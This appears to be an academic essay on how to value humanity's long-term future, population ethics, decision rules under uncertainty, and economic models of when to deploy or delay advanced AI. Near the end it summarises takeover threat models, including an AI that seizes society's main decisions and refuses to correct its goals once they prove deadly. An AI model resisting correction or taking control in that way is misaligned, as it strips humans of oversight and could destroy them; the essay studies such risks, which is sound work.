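| 10,000 | 10,000 W | 10,000 W | 0 W |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 W | 999,901 W | −99 W |

One rule, known as Γ-maxmin, is to choose the option whose total value is highest in its worst case. Both options are at their worst when λ is −1,000, and going ahead is better there, so the rule favours going ahead even though the policy could do 99 W of harm. It would do the same if the lowest plausible λ were 5,000. The rule accepts a risk of extinction because it compares the options at the lowest plausible value of the future, where extinction would destroy the least value.

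The rule gives the cautious answer only if the government measures each option by its regret, or how far it could fall short of the best choice. Going ahead could fall short by 99 W and refusing by only 1.1 W, so a government that minimises its greatest regret should refuse. Mogensen's main objection to Γ-maxmin is that it forces people to act as though the worst estimate were true, and minimising the greatest regret also makes the decision depend on one extreme value of λ.

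Planners sometimes look instead for an option that is acceptable across many models. Suppose an option is acceptable if it falls no more than 0.5 W short of the better choice. Refusing is then acceptable if λ is at least 5,000, and going ahead is acceptable if λ is at most 15,000. With a thousand models spaced evenly across the range, refusing is acceptable in about 99% of them and going ahead in fewer than 2%. But if the planners use eight models, with λ at −1,000 and at each power of ten from 1 to 1,000,000, going ahead is acceptable in six and refusing in three. Counting models amounts to giving each one the same probability, so this rule has the same problem as the book of unknown colour.

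Mogensen thinks the most defensible rule may be maximality, which forbids an option only if some other option is better on every probability function. Under this rule, the government may either go ahead or refuse, because each is better at one end of the range. Speeding up science is also optional, because all of Clancy's break-evens fall inside the same range.

Maximality sometimes permits a compromise that is never the best choice. A reduced version of the policy, for example, might carry half the risk but have benefits of only 0.4 W. The full policy would still be best when λ is below 10,000, and refusing would be best when λ is above 10,000. But the reduced version beats refusal when λ is below 8,000 and beats the full policy when λ is above 12,000. Neither alternative is better than the reduced version at every value of λ, so maximality permits it. A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls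 the liberal rule, permits only options that are best on at least one probability function, so it would forbid the reduced version.

A more serious problem is that λ might be negative. If it were −1,000, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction would be worth 0.1 W. Maximality would therefore permit a government to take that risk even if the policy had no other benefits.

### Reasons that don't depend on future welfare

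Almost everyone would think it wrong to risk extinction for nothing, including people who have no idea whether the future will be good. This suggests that they have reasons for opposing extinction besides the total welfare of future people.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value today depends on the expectation that others will live after them. Medical research that will take a century, for example, would seem largely pointless if nobody would benefit from it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. These harms mostly affect people who know that extinction is coming, so they may be small if it is sudden and unexpected.

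Johann Frick's argument covers sudden extinction too. He thinks humanity is valuable in itself, which gives people a reason to ensure that it survives but not to create as many people as possible. On this view, a future with 10 billion people need not be ten times as valuable as one with one billion, and the number of people who could live in the Milky Way hardly matters. But a government can't use this view, or Ord's partnership between generations, to work out how much risk to accept for a given benefit.

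In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) want researchers to study extinction without first agreeing on why it would be bad. They criticise definitions of existential risk that refer to lost value or potential, because researchers who use them must decide what is valuable before they can say what is dangerous. Under Bostrom's definition, for instance, a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They also cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends only on its outcomes.

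In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp propose studying the probability of global catastrophes and of extinction separately from two ethical questions: what is bad about extinction, and what kinds of society are worth having. They also object to calculating expected values when the probabilities are deeply uncertain, because the numbers can make a researcher's personal values look objective. They want a much wider group of people to decide which risks humanity should take.

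Separating the questions makes sense for some purposes. Forecasters can estimate the chance that an engineered virus will kill everyone without a view about λ, and a forecast is easier to trust if it doesn't depend on the forecaster's hopes for the far future. But anyone making a decision has to consider the questions together. A citizens' assembly might have more right than a philosopher to decide on the imaginary policy, but it would face the same choice.

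### What a decision implies

If the assembly approves the policy, it seems to have put an upper limit on the value of the future. Someone who maximises expected value would approve it only if λ is at most the break-even multiple of 10,000. Declining to name a figure doesn't seem to avoid setting this limit, because anyone can work it out from the decision.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that a choice reveals a value only if one option must be better or the two must be exactly equal. Many choices aren't like that. Someone choosing between a job near their parents and a job abroad may think neither is better, and still think so if one of them paid an extra £100 a year. If the jobs were exactly equal, the extra £100 would make that one better. Similarly, raising the policy's benefits from 1 W to 1.1 W moves the break-even multiple from 10,000 to 11,000, which is still well inside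 the range. Both options therefore remain permissible, and an assembly can pick one without committing itself to λ being above or below any particular figure.

This reply works well for a single decision but less well for a series. Suppose one ministry approves the imaginary policy, and another spends 2 W on a safety programme that removes a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction. The first decision is permissible because λ might be below 10,000, and the second because λ might be above 20,000. Together they leave the risk unchanged and waste 1 W. Mogensen discusses a similar problem in which taking two bets guarantees a profit of $5, but maximality permits a person to turn down each of them.

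A government can avoid this by judging its decisions together, since doing both is worse than doing neither whatever λ is. But ministries make decisions years apart and seldom consult each other. It would be simpler to give them all the same λ, as transport officials use one value of a statistical life for every road. A shared λ would help keep decisions consistent even if nobody believed it was the true value of the future.

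A range of values for λ can also be enough to settle some decisions. If a policy has benefits of 1 W and a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction, its break-even multiple is 10 million. This is above the top of the range, so going ahead is better for every value of λ in the range.

Leigh accepts that the probabilities are uncertain in this deep sense. Insurers can price house fires because long records show that about one house in 300 has a fire each year. There are no such records for human extinction, and the worst danger may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Leigh still thinks governments should attempt cost-benefit analysis, because giving it up would deprive them of "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss". He would have them ask how a new technology affects the yearly chance of extinction as well as productivity, which they can do without agreeing on λ.

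He also argues that uncertainty is a reason to give prevention more weight, because nobody can learn from an extinction and try again. This assumes that the future is worth having. In Leigh's model, total welfare falls to zero and stays there when humanity dies out, so extinction is a loss only if later welfare would have been positive.

But the chance to learn may also matter to someone who doesn't know whether the future will be good, because people who survive can notice that things are going badly and improve them. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1,000,000 W or −1,000,000 W, so that λ is zero. If people in the bad future have a 50% chance of noticing in time and bringing its value up to zero, λ rises to 250,000. That chance depends on who is in charge of the bad future. The rulers of a permanent dictatorship might see no reason to change it, and their subjects might be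 unable to.

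## Whether present welfare is a suitable measure of the future

If ministries are to share one λ, they need a unit to measure it in. A year of present world welfare, W, can be that unit even if the future looks nothing like the present, because a unit doesn't have to resemble the thing it measures. Astronomers can give the distance to a star in kilometres, the same unit we use for roads. An analyst can write any finite positive value as λW, assuming only that present welfare adds up to something positive and that the value of the future belongs on the same scale.

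Someone who chooses λ by imagining more years like ours assumes much more. Clancy suggests this as one way to judge whether a multiple is reasonable. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who once said he expected about 10 billion people to keep living on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Five centuries with today's population and welfare would make λ 500. If people were ten times as rich, each year would count for about 2.2 W, and 10,000 such years would be worth about 22,000 W, which is more than 18,967 W, the lower of the superforecasters' two break-evens.

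Counting years in this way assumes that welfare adds up across people and time, that we know what level of welfare counts as zero, and that we can compare future lives with our own. Using the result to judge a policy also assumes that the policy affects only whether humanity reaches the future, not how good that future is.

### Adding up people and years

Suppose survival would add 10 billion people for 10,000 years, all with today's average welfare. On Clancy's scale, each gets 2 units a year, for a total of 200 trillion units, or 12,500 W. Other ways of valuing a population give different answers.

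| View | What makes a population better | Value of the added lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total | a larger sum of welfare | 12,500 W |
| Critical level, at half of today's welfare | a larger sum of welfare above that level | 6,250 W |
| Average | higher average welfare | 0 |
| Existing people only | more welfare for people already alive | 0 |

The total view is the simplest, but it implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one, however good the lives in the smaller one are. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 10 billion people with 2 units of welfare each have less total welfare than 2.1 trillion people with 0.01 units each.

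A critical-level view avoids this by subtracting a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare before adding. With c at 1 unit, the added people count for 1 unit a year instead of 2. Lives with welfare between zero and c are worth living, yet on this view adding them makes the world worse. A large enough population of such lives would be worse than any given population in misery, which many people find just as hard to accept. The answer also depends heavily on c. If c were 2.5 units, slightly above today's average, the added lives would be worth −3,125 W and extinction would be an improvement.

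If c applies to each life rather than each year, the value of the future also depends on how long people live, which a count of present years leaves out. Suppose a life has to contain the equivalent of 40 years at today's welfare before it improves the world. If people live for 80 years, half of their welfare counts, and the future is worth 6,250 W. If they live for 800 years, with the same number alive at any time, 95% of it counts, and the future is worth 11,875 W.

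On the average view, adding people who are as well off as everyone else adds no value. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) imagine 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1. We could raise all of them to 2, or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if there are enough of them, but on the average view, raising the existing people is better no matter how many we could create.

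Someone who counts only existing people gives the added lives no value because all of them would be new. But they would also have to ignore future suffering, so they would see nothing wrong with leaving a poison that would cause people agony in 500 years. Counting future suffering but not future happiness would fix this problem but would make λ negative.

### The average view in a large world

The table's zero for the average view assumes that everyone in the average has today's welfare. An average over everyone who has ever lived would include past generations and probably animals. Tarsney and Thomas use "background population" to mean everyone whose existence and welfare don't depend on our choice. They prove that if this population is large enough, the average view ranks options in nearly the same way as a critical-level view.

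The reason is fairly simple. Suppose the background population has N members with average welfare b, and survival adds M people with average welfare f. The average then rises by

M(f − b)/(N + M)

If N is much larger than M, this is almost exactly M(f − b)/N. Doubling the number of added people therefore doubles the gain, as on a critical-level view with c equal to b. Dividing by N doesn't change the ranking because N is the same for every option.

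The published version, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024), estimates how large the background is. At least 100 billion wild mammals have probably been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. If a tenth of them died each year, about 6.6 × 10^17 have lived. Fish and other vertebrates bring the figure to at least 5 × 10^20 over 500 million years. A human population of 10 billion that lasted 10,000 years would include only 10^12 lives, if each lasted a century.

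Most wild animals die young, so their average lifetime welfare is probably close to zero. If b is zero, the average view gives the added lives about the same value as the total view does, which is 12,500 W.

The effect is weaker when the future at stake is larger. Tarsney and Thomas consider a future of 10^17 people, each twice as well off as people today, with a 50% chance that a catastrophe prevents it. The table converts their results into what the present generation should be willing to give up to reduce that chance by one in 100 million.

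| View and background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| Average, no background | 0.000002% |
| Average, background of 10^13 | 0.004% |
| Average, background of 10^20 | 20% |
| Critical level of zero, any background | 20% |

If humanity settled the galaxy, the future population could be far larger than the number of animals that have ever lived on Earth. The average view would then match the critical-level view only if there were also enormous numbers of aliens. Nobody knows whether there are, but there may be, since the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part humans could ever reach.

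Perhaps a mouse should count for less than a person. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested one fiftieth, which would still leave a background of about 10^16. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to about 10^13, a thousand times the present human population.

Leaving out everyone whose life we can't affect would be more drastic. Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who hold the average view can then work against each other. Ann must create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before Bob makes a decision, or one person with a welfare of −1, who will still be alive afterwards. Bob must then create either three people with a welfare of 5 or one person with a welfare of 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob leaves that person out and prefers the single person at 6. If she creates the person at −1, he prefers the three at 5 because they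 raise the average more. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, since her average is then 3.5 instead of 3. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

If we judge outcomes by average welfare, the value of humanity's future depends on how prehistoric mice felt, which is absurd. This seems to me the best defence of adding up welfare instead, because then we don't need to know anything about the mice to value humanity's future. Anyone who still holds the average view could learn something from research into which animals are conscious and how good their lives are. On the narrower view that only existing people count, such facts make no difference.

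Adding up people's welfare is also open to doubt within a single generation. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between societies that differed in average life satisfaction and in inequality, without knowing their own place in them. They were averse to inequality, so they weren't just adding up the scores. If extra welfare matters less for people who already have plenty, rich descendants add less to λ. For instance, if value rises with the square root of welfare, making everyone ten times as rich multiplies the value of a year by about 1.5 instead of 2.2. But the experiment doesn't show that welfare itself shouldn't be added up, because a step from 2 to 3 on the survey scale may improve someone's life more than a step from 8 to 9.

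Adding welfare across years has a similar difficulty, because the total ignores order. A civilisation that rises from poverty to happiness can have the same total as one that declines from happiness to poverty, and many people would prefer the one that rises. Order probably matters less than the choice between the views in the table, since few people would value a history thousands of times more for being slightly better ordered.

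### Where zero lies

A year of life has zero welfare if living it is neither better nor worse than not living it. The position of zero matters if future people are better or worse off than we are, but not if they live exactly as well, because 12,500 years at today's population and welfare are worth 12,500 W wherever zero is.

On Clancy's scale, a tenfold increase in income adds 2.3 units to the 2 that a person scores today, so a year becomes worth about 2.2 W. If people scored 1 today, the same increase would make a year worth 3.3 W, because the 2.3 units would be larger relative to the starting score.

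The 2 comes from Open Philanthropy, which needed to compare charities that save lives with charities that raise incomes. It used to value a healthy year of life at 1 unit on this logarithmic scale and later doubled that. The table shows what some of the figures it considered would mean for Clancy's function.

| Value of a healthy year today | Basis | Value of a year at ten times today's income | Income at which welfare is zero |
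|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | a study in rural Bangladesh | 4.7 W | 54% of today's |
| 1 | Open Philanthropy's old figure | 3.3 W | 37% |
| 1.6 | GiveWell, a charity evaluator | 2.4 W | 20% |
| 2 | Open Philanthropy's new figure | 2.2 W | 14% |
| 4 | top of the usual range in rich countries | 1.6 W | 2% |
| 7 | a study in China | 1.3 W | 0.1% |

The studies mostly derive these figures from the value of a statistical life. For example, poor families surveyed in Kenya and Ghana valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Open Philanthropy also used life satisfaction surveys, in which a very poor person's income had to rise about 64-fold for their score to double. This suggests a value of about 4. Open Philanthropy calls any particular choice "fairly arbitrary" and says it preferred a visibly round number.

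The last column of the table shows why such figures are awkward for valuing whole lives. Taken literally, Clancy's function implies that anyone with less than 14% of today's average income would be better off dead. Clancy avoids this implication by assuming that everyone in a given year has the same income and that a year of life today is worth 2 units to everyone.

The choice of starting point has a large effect if growth continues. With 1% growth and a 0.05% discount rate, Clancy values the future at 18,967 W using a starting point of 2. A starting point of 1 raises this to about 36,000 W. The break-even multiples would rise by less, because the benefits of science would also grow. Clancy roughly estimates that a year of science raises lifetime welfare by 0.125% through income and 0.261% through health. Halving the starting point doubles the income gain but leaves the health gain unchanged,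 so the total benefit grows by about a third.

Survey estimates of where zero welfare lies also differ. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* reports a pilot study in which people said that, on average, they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with their lives at 5.3 out of 10, and indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. If everyone's score rose from 6 to 8, their welfare would almost quadruple if zero is at 5.3, but rise by about 40% if it is at 1.3.

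The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) says that a neutral point of 5 is arguably too high, because many people score below 5 and extending their lives would then count as harm. A neutral point of 0 would mean that no life could be bad, however much pain it contained, because nobody can score below 0. *Global life satisfaction distribution* quotes William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, in which he reports finding only two small studies that directly address the question.

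The best defence of Clancy's value of 2 is that it roughly matches how people behave. Most people act as though their lives are well worth continuing, and a value near zero would be hard to reconcile with what they give up to stay alive. But someone may want to go on living because they fear dying or have children to look after, and neither reason shows that creating another life like theirs is good. Larger surveys could ask people which parts of their lives they would rather skip and whether they are glad to have been born, but which answer should set the zero point would still be a moral question.

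If the answer were very close to today's average, W would no longer be a useful unit. If a healthy year were worth 0.1 units, for example, a tenfold rise in income would make each year worth 24 W, and small errors in the 0.1 would greatly change λ. If present welfare were negative, the value of a good future would be a negative multiple of W.

### Lives unlike ours

Comparing people's welfare is difficult even when researchers can survey them. Two people who both rate their lives at 7 out of 10 may not be equally satisfied. The Happier Lives Institute's pilot found tentative evidence that steps on the scale are roughly equal in size, but researchers cannot survey people who will be born thousands of years from now.

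If that person is a mind running on a computer, it is unclear whether to count calendar time or the time they experience. Suppose 10 billion digital people exist for 10,000 calendar years and think a hundred times as fast as we do. If an hour of their experience is as good as an hour of ours, their welfare is 12,500 W in calendar time and 1,250,000 W in experienced time. Experienced time seems the better measure, since a year of pain would be no less bad if a computer ran through it in four days. Either figure would be zero if the programs weren't conscious, because they would have no welfare.

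Giving different kinds of mind different weights could change the count just as much. Humans have roughly 2,875 times as many neurons in the cortex as mice. If mice count for less on that basis, a future mind with 2,875 times as many as ours might count for 2,875 people. Tarsney and Thomas object that such weights conflict with giving everyone's interests equal consideration and could make some humans count for less than others.

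The methods behind Clancy's scale can't settle this. Plant (2022) notes in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework* that the framework in practice compares only two outcomes, higher incomes and extra years of life. These might not apply to a digital mind, which might have no income or natural lifespan.

Still, rough comparisons are often good enough. Most of us are confident that life is better in a prosperous city today than in a medieval famine, although we have no common scale for the two. If human descendants' welfare is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, the 12,500 W becomes a range from about 4,200 W to 37,500 W. The whole range is above both the experts' break-evens, 95 and 472. The uncertainty could change the decision if we use the superforecasters' estimates. For digital minds, the range starts at zero. To narrow it, we would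 need a theory of consciousness tested on humans and animals that we could reasonably extend to computers.

The loss from extinction also depends on what would be left, because any value the world still has without humanity reduces the loss. Clancy's extinction-level events include pandemics that leave some survivors but destroy society completely. If survivors' descendants fully rebuilt civilisation after half of all extinction-level events, the expected loss would halve, and his lowest break-even would rise from 95 to about 190.

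The loss from extinction also depends on its cause. An engineered virus would kill people and leave nothing to replace them, but an AI system that destroyed humanity might build its own civilisation. MacAskill treats an AI takeover as having roughly zero value, much like extinction. This is reasonable if the AI has no experiences or uses its resources for nothing worthwhile. If its civilisation were worth a quarter of ours, however, the loss would be 0.75λW, compared with the full λW for a virus. The best argument for assuming zero is that an AI successor would have to be conscious and live well to have value, and there is little reason yet to expect either. Justifying the same assumption for a virus mainly requires evidence about whether small groups of survivors would recover.

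### Policies that change how good the future is

Clancy assumes that faster science changes the chance of reaching the future beyond the forecast but not how good that future will be. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose humanity has a 90% chance of reaching the future worth 12,500 W. Raising the chance to 100% gains 1,250 W. Making the future 10% better while leaving the chance at 90% gains 1,125 W. If survival is already almost certain, the same improvement gains almost 1,250 W.

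*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The usual way of using λ treats F as fixed.

Letting F change can remove the need to know λ. Suppose the imaginary policy, with its benefits of 1 W and its one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing extinction, also made the future about 0.01% better for everyone who reached it, just enough to offset the expected loss of 0.0001λW. The gain and loss would cancel whether λ is 100 or a trillion, leaving the 1 W of forecast benefits.

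The improvement needed to justify faster science is similarly small. On the experts' forecasts, a year of extra science adds about 0.023 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so a lasting improvement of about 0.023% in the future would offset it. Clancy assumes that, within the forecastable period, a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. For people with today's income, that is a 0.125% gain in welfare, more than five times what is needed. Even for people ten times as rich, the gain is about 0.06%.

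Clancy has good reason not to extend that gain indefinitely. If scientists would have made the same discoveries a year later anyway, the gain may disappear once growth stops or AI transforms the economy. The best defence of treating F as fixed is that such gains fade, while extinction is permanent. This is probably true of most gains from a year of science.

In *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series, MacAskill (2025) says he thinks people should pay far more attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. He estimates that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future will probably be less than 10% as good as the best one we could achieve. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best, a gain of 2% of the best future's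 value. Making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80%, would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% of the best would gain as much as removing all the risk.

| Chance of survival | Value of the future if humanity survives, compared with the best | Gain from perfecting the future, divided by gain from ensuring survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
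| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

These ratios compare completely solving each problem, which nobody can do. Suppose a donor could either remove a tenth of the risk to survival or close a thousandth of the gap between the expected future and the best one. With the figures in the first row, the first option gains 0.2% of the best future's value and the second gains 0.072%. MacAskill accepts that improving the future may be harder, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

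The 10% is also hard to check, because it depends on a best future that nobody can describe. MacAskill suggests that a world with everything people now want and none of today's obvious faults might be only slightly better than the present, compared with what is possible. His chart of possible futures places that world near the bottom of the scale, close to a future that extends present human life for just as long. If he is right, imagining more years like ours gives a poor idea of what humanity could lose. But his scale assumes that value can keep rising far beyond anything we can picture. If welfare above a comfortable level adds little value, an ordinary good future would already be much closer to the best.

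He also points out that a world that only just escapes extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in some other way. The futures that a safety measure saves may therefore be worse than average. If they are half as good as average, raising survival from 90% to 100% in the earlier example gains 625 W, not 1,250 W. The λ for a pandemic programme should be the value of the futures that the programme would save.

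Safety measures can also affect the quality of the future. Suppose a surveillance system would raise humanity's chance of survival by 1 percentage point but also raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 2 points. If a future under the dictatorship would be half as good as one without it, the gain and the loss cancel. An analyst who looked only at survival would approve the system for any large λ.

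Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched MacAskill's series, says that people who give to benefit the long-term future mostly focus on survival. MacAskill thinks improving the quality of that future is more neglected. He suggests preventing small groups from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values that it can reflect on, and deciding early who may use space and what rights digital minds should have. He would rather people aim for what he calls "viatopia" than commit to one vision of utopia. Viatopia is a society with very little existential risk, where many moral views survive and people make major decisions carefully.

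Whether F can be treated as fixed depends mostly on how long the effects of such efforts would last. Historians could study whether old constitutions and conquests still change how people live, or whether countries would have ended up much the same without them. But that evidence covers centuries at most and comes from a time when no government could make its institutions permanent. If advanced AI makes that possible, a decision about who controls the AI could affect quality for as long as humanity exists. A year of extra research into cancer or crops is much less likely to have such a lasting effect, and anyone who claims it would should be able to explain how.

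## How the valuation changes the case for delaying advanced AI

Advanced AI might cure most diseases and make everyone much richer, or it might kill everyone. If developers could make it safer by waiting, most of the harm from the delay would fall on people alive now, because some of them would die before the benefits arrived. Later generations would get much of the extra safety. How long to wait therefore depends heavily on how much the future is worth.

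Suppose a delay costs people alive now 0.5 W in lost benefits and cuts the chance of extinction by Δ. Extinction would cost people alive now about 40 W. It would also destroy the welfare of everyone born later, which is written F here and measured in W. The delay is worthwhile if

Δ × (40 + F) > 0.5

The delay has to cut the risk by at least 1.25 percentage points if F is zero, about 0.36 points if F is 100 W, and only 0.0026 points, or about one in 38,000, if F is 19,000 W. (The last two values of F are close to two of Clancy's break-even multiples for a year of science, 95 and 18,967.) With either of the first two values, a delay that lowered the risk from 10% to 9.9% would lose more value than it gained. With the third, the same reduction would be worth 19 W, nearly forty times the value lost by delaying.

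The example assumes that a delay only makes the benefits of AI arrive a little later. If society gave up the technology for good, later generations would also miss out on those benefits, so the loss would grow with F.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of running it raises consumption per person by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If people survive until society stops running the AI, they and their descendants keep the level of consumption they have reached.

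Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for one year therefore gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses 6% (1% of six years' consumption). The gain is larger, so society should start. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

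How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with γ (the η of the Ramsey formula).

| γ | Best number of years to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's loss is 12% and society should never start, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

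The value of the future makes no difference to these results. Faster growth benefits everyone who will ever live, and extinction harms all of them, so doubling the number of future people doubles both the benefit and the harm. Someone who thinks the future is worth 100 W should run the AI for as long as someone who thinks it is worth 1,000,000 W. Ignoring the future's value is reasonable if the choice is between having the benefits of AI and never having them, but not if society could have them a decade later at less risk.

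The choice of welfare scale matters a great deal, however. Clancy's scale corresponds to a γ of 1, with a year of life worth two years of consumption instead of six. On that scale, society should run Jones's AI even at a yearly extinction risk of 2%, continuing for 30 years until people consume 20 times as much and accepting a 45% chance of extinction over that period. Clancy's scale may be adequate for valuing a year of ordinary science, but it has no upper limit, which makes risking extinction for enormous wealth look very attractive.

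With a γ of 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit. If a person today scores 6 on Jones's scale, the limit is 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. Even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth or a twelfth better than it is now.

### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, society chooses whether to adopt AI, and all the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

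| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Going from a score of 6 to a score of 7 would be worth a one-in-seven risk of extinction, or about 14%, if people would otherwise stay at 6 for ever. But ordinary growth would also bring them close to 7 eventually. At the discount rate Jones uses, this halves the advantage of getting there at once, which reduces the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If he discounts the future less, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because AI only brings forward what most future people would have had anyway, while extinction would take it from all of them. The delay example also weighs a temporary benefit against a permanent loss.

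Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because the value of an extra year of life isn't subject to the limit on how much consumption can benefit a person. Jones writes that the reduction in deaths is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

When the benefits include longer lives, giving the future more weight raises rather than lowers the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones lowers the discount rate until the distant future counts for nearly as much as the present, the acceptable risk with infinite consumption and longer lives rises from about 30% to 91%. His model keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler case he gives, a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that.

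This result assumes there is room for the extra people. If couples had fewer children as lives grew longer, so that the population stayed the same, the total number of years lived would not change, and on the total view longer lives would justify no extra risk. The calculation also compares adopting AI now with never having the longer lives. If society waited 50 years and then adopted AI safely, only the people who died during the wait would miss out on longer lives.

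Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research, and that it may be best to wait until research can't lower the risk any further. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. An error in the original code caused it to miss some of the best options, and Houlden's August 2025 correction reports that a pause is worthwhile in some cases. Jones also says that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than his tables suggest.

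### A danger that arrives later

In Jones's second model, anyone who survives the launch of AI is safe from it. Growiec and Prettner drop this assumption in *The Economics of p(doom)* and consider an AI that takes over society's main decisions and serves people well at first, but later causes their extinction. This could happen if its actions had unforeseen side effects, such as the slow buildup of a pollutant, and it refused to change its goals once the danger became clear. They call an AI "corrigible" if it can correct its goals in such a case.

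Their estimate of the total risk combines four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals isn't corrigible. If each is 50%, the total risk is about 19%, and a third of it comes from AI that starts with good goals but isn't corrigible.

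Growiec and Prettner agree with Jones that the answer depends on whether welfare has an upper limit, and they think the evidence favours one. Assuming a limit, they find that a planner acting for humanity might prefer to forgo advanced AI if some risk always remained. They are more cautious than Jones partly because their welfare formula includes consumption and humanity's survival but has no separate term for longer individual lives.

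If an AI served people well for a century and then destroyed humanity, almost all of the loss would fall on people who are not yet born, so a government that counted only people alive today would see little reason to delay the AI. Tests before launch might not reveal the danger, since the AI's goals would be good at that stage.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom's earlier work helped make the case that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else. In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for future work what he calls the impersonal perspective, which includes everyone who might ever live.

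About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would reverse ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old today. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years.

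If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after success were also twice as good.

Bostrom then allows for a delay during which safety work reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying now (one in 40), m₁ the yearly chance after success (one in 1,400), and r the rate at which the risk from AI declines. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

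(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and then launch. The initial risk affects how long it takes to reach this level but not the level itself. The table applies the formula to several cases. A fall of 5% a year means that the risk loses a twentieth of its remaining size each year.

| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
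| 20% | no delay | no delay | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |
| *Risk remaining after a delay* | *69%* | *32%* | *10%* | *3%* |

A long delay isn't worthwhile if safety improves very quickly, because people don't need to wait long, or if it hardly improves, because waiting gains them little while 2.5% of them die each year. If launching has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because an even chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 700 years.

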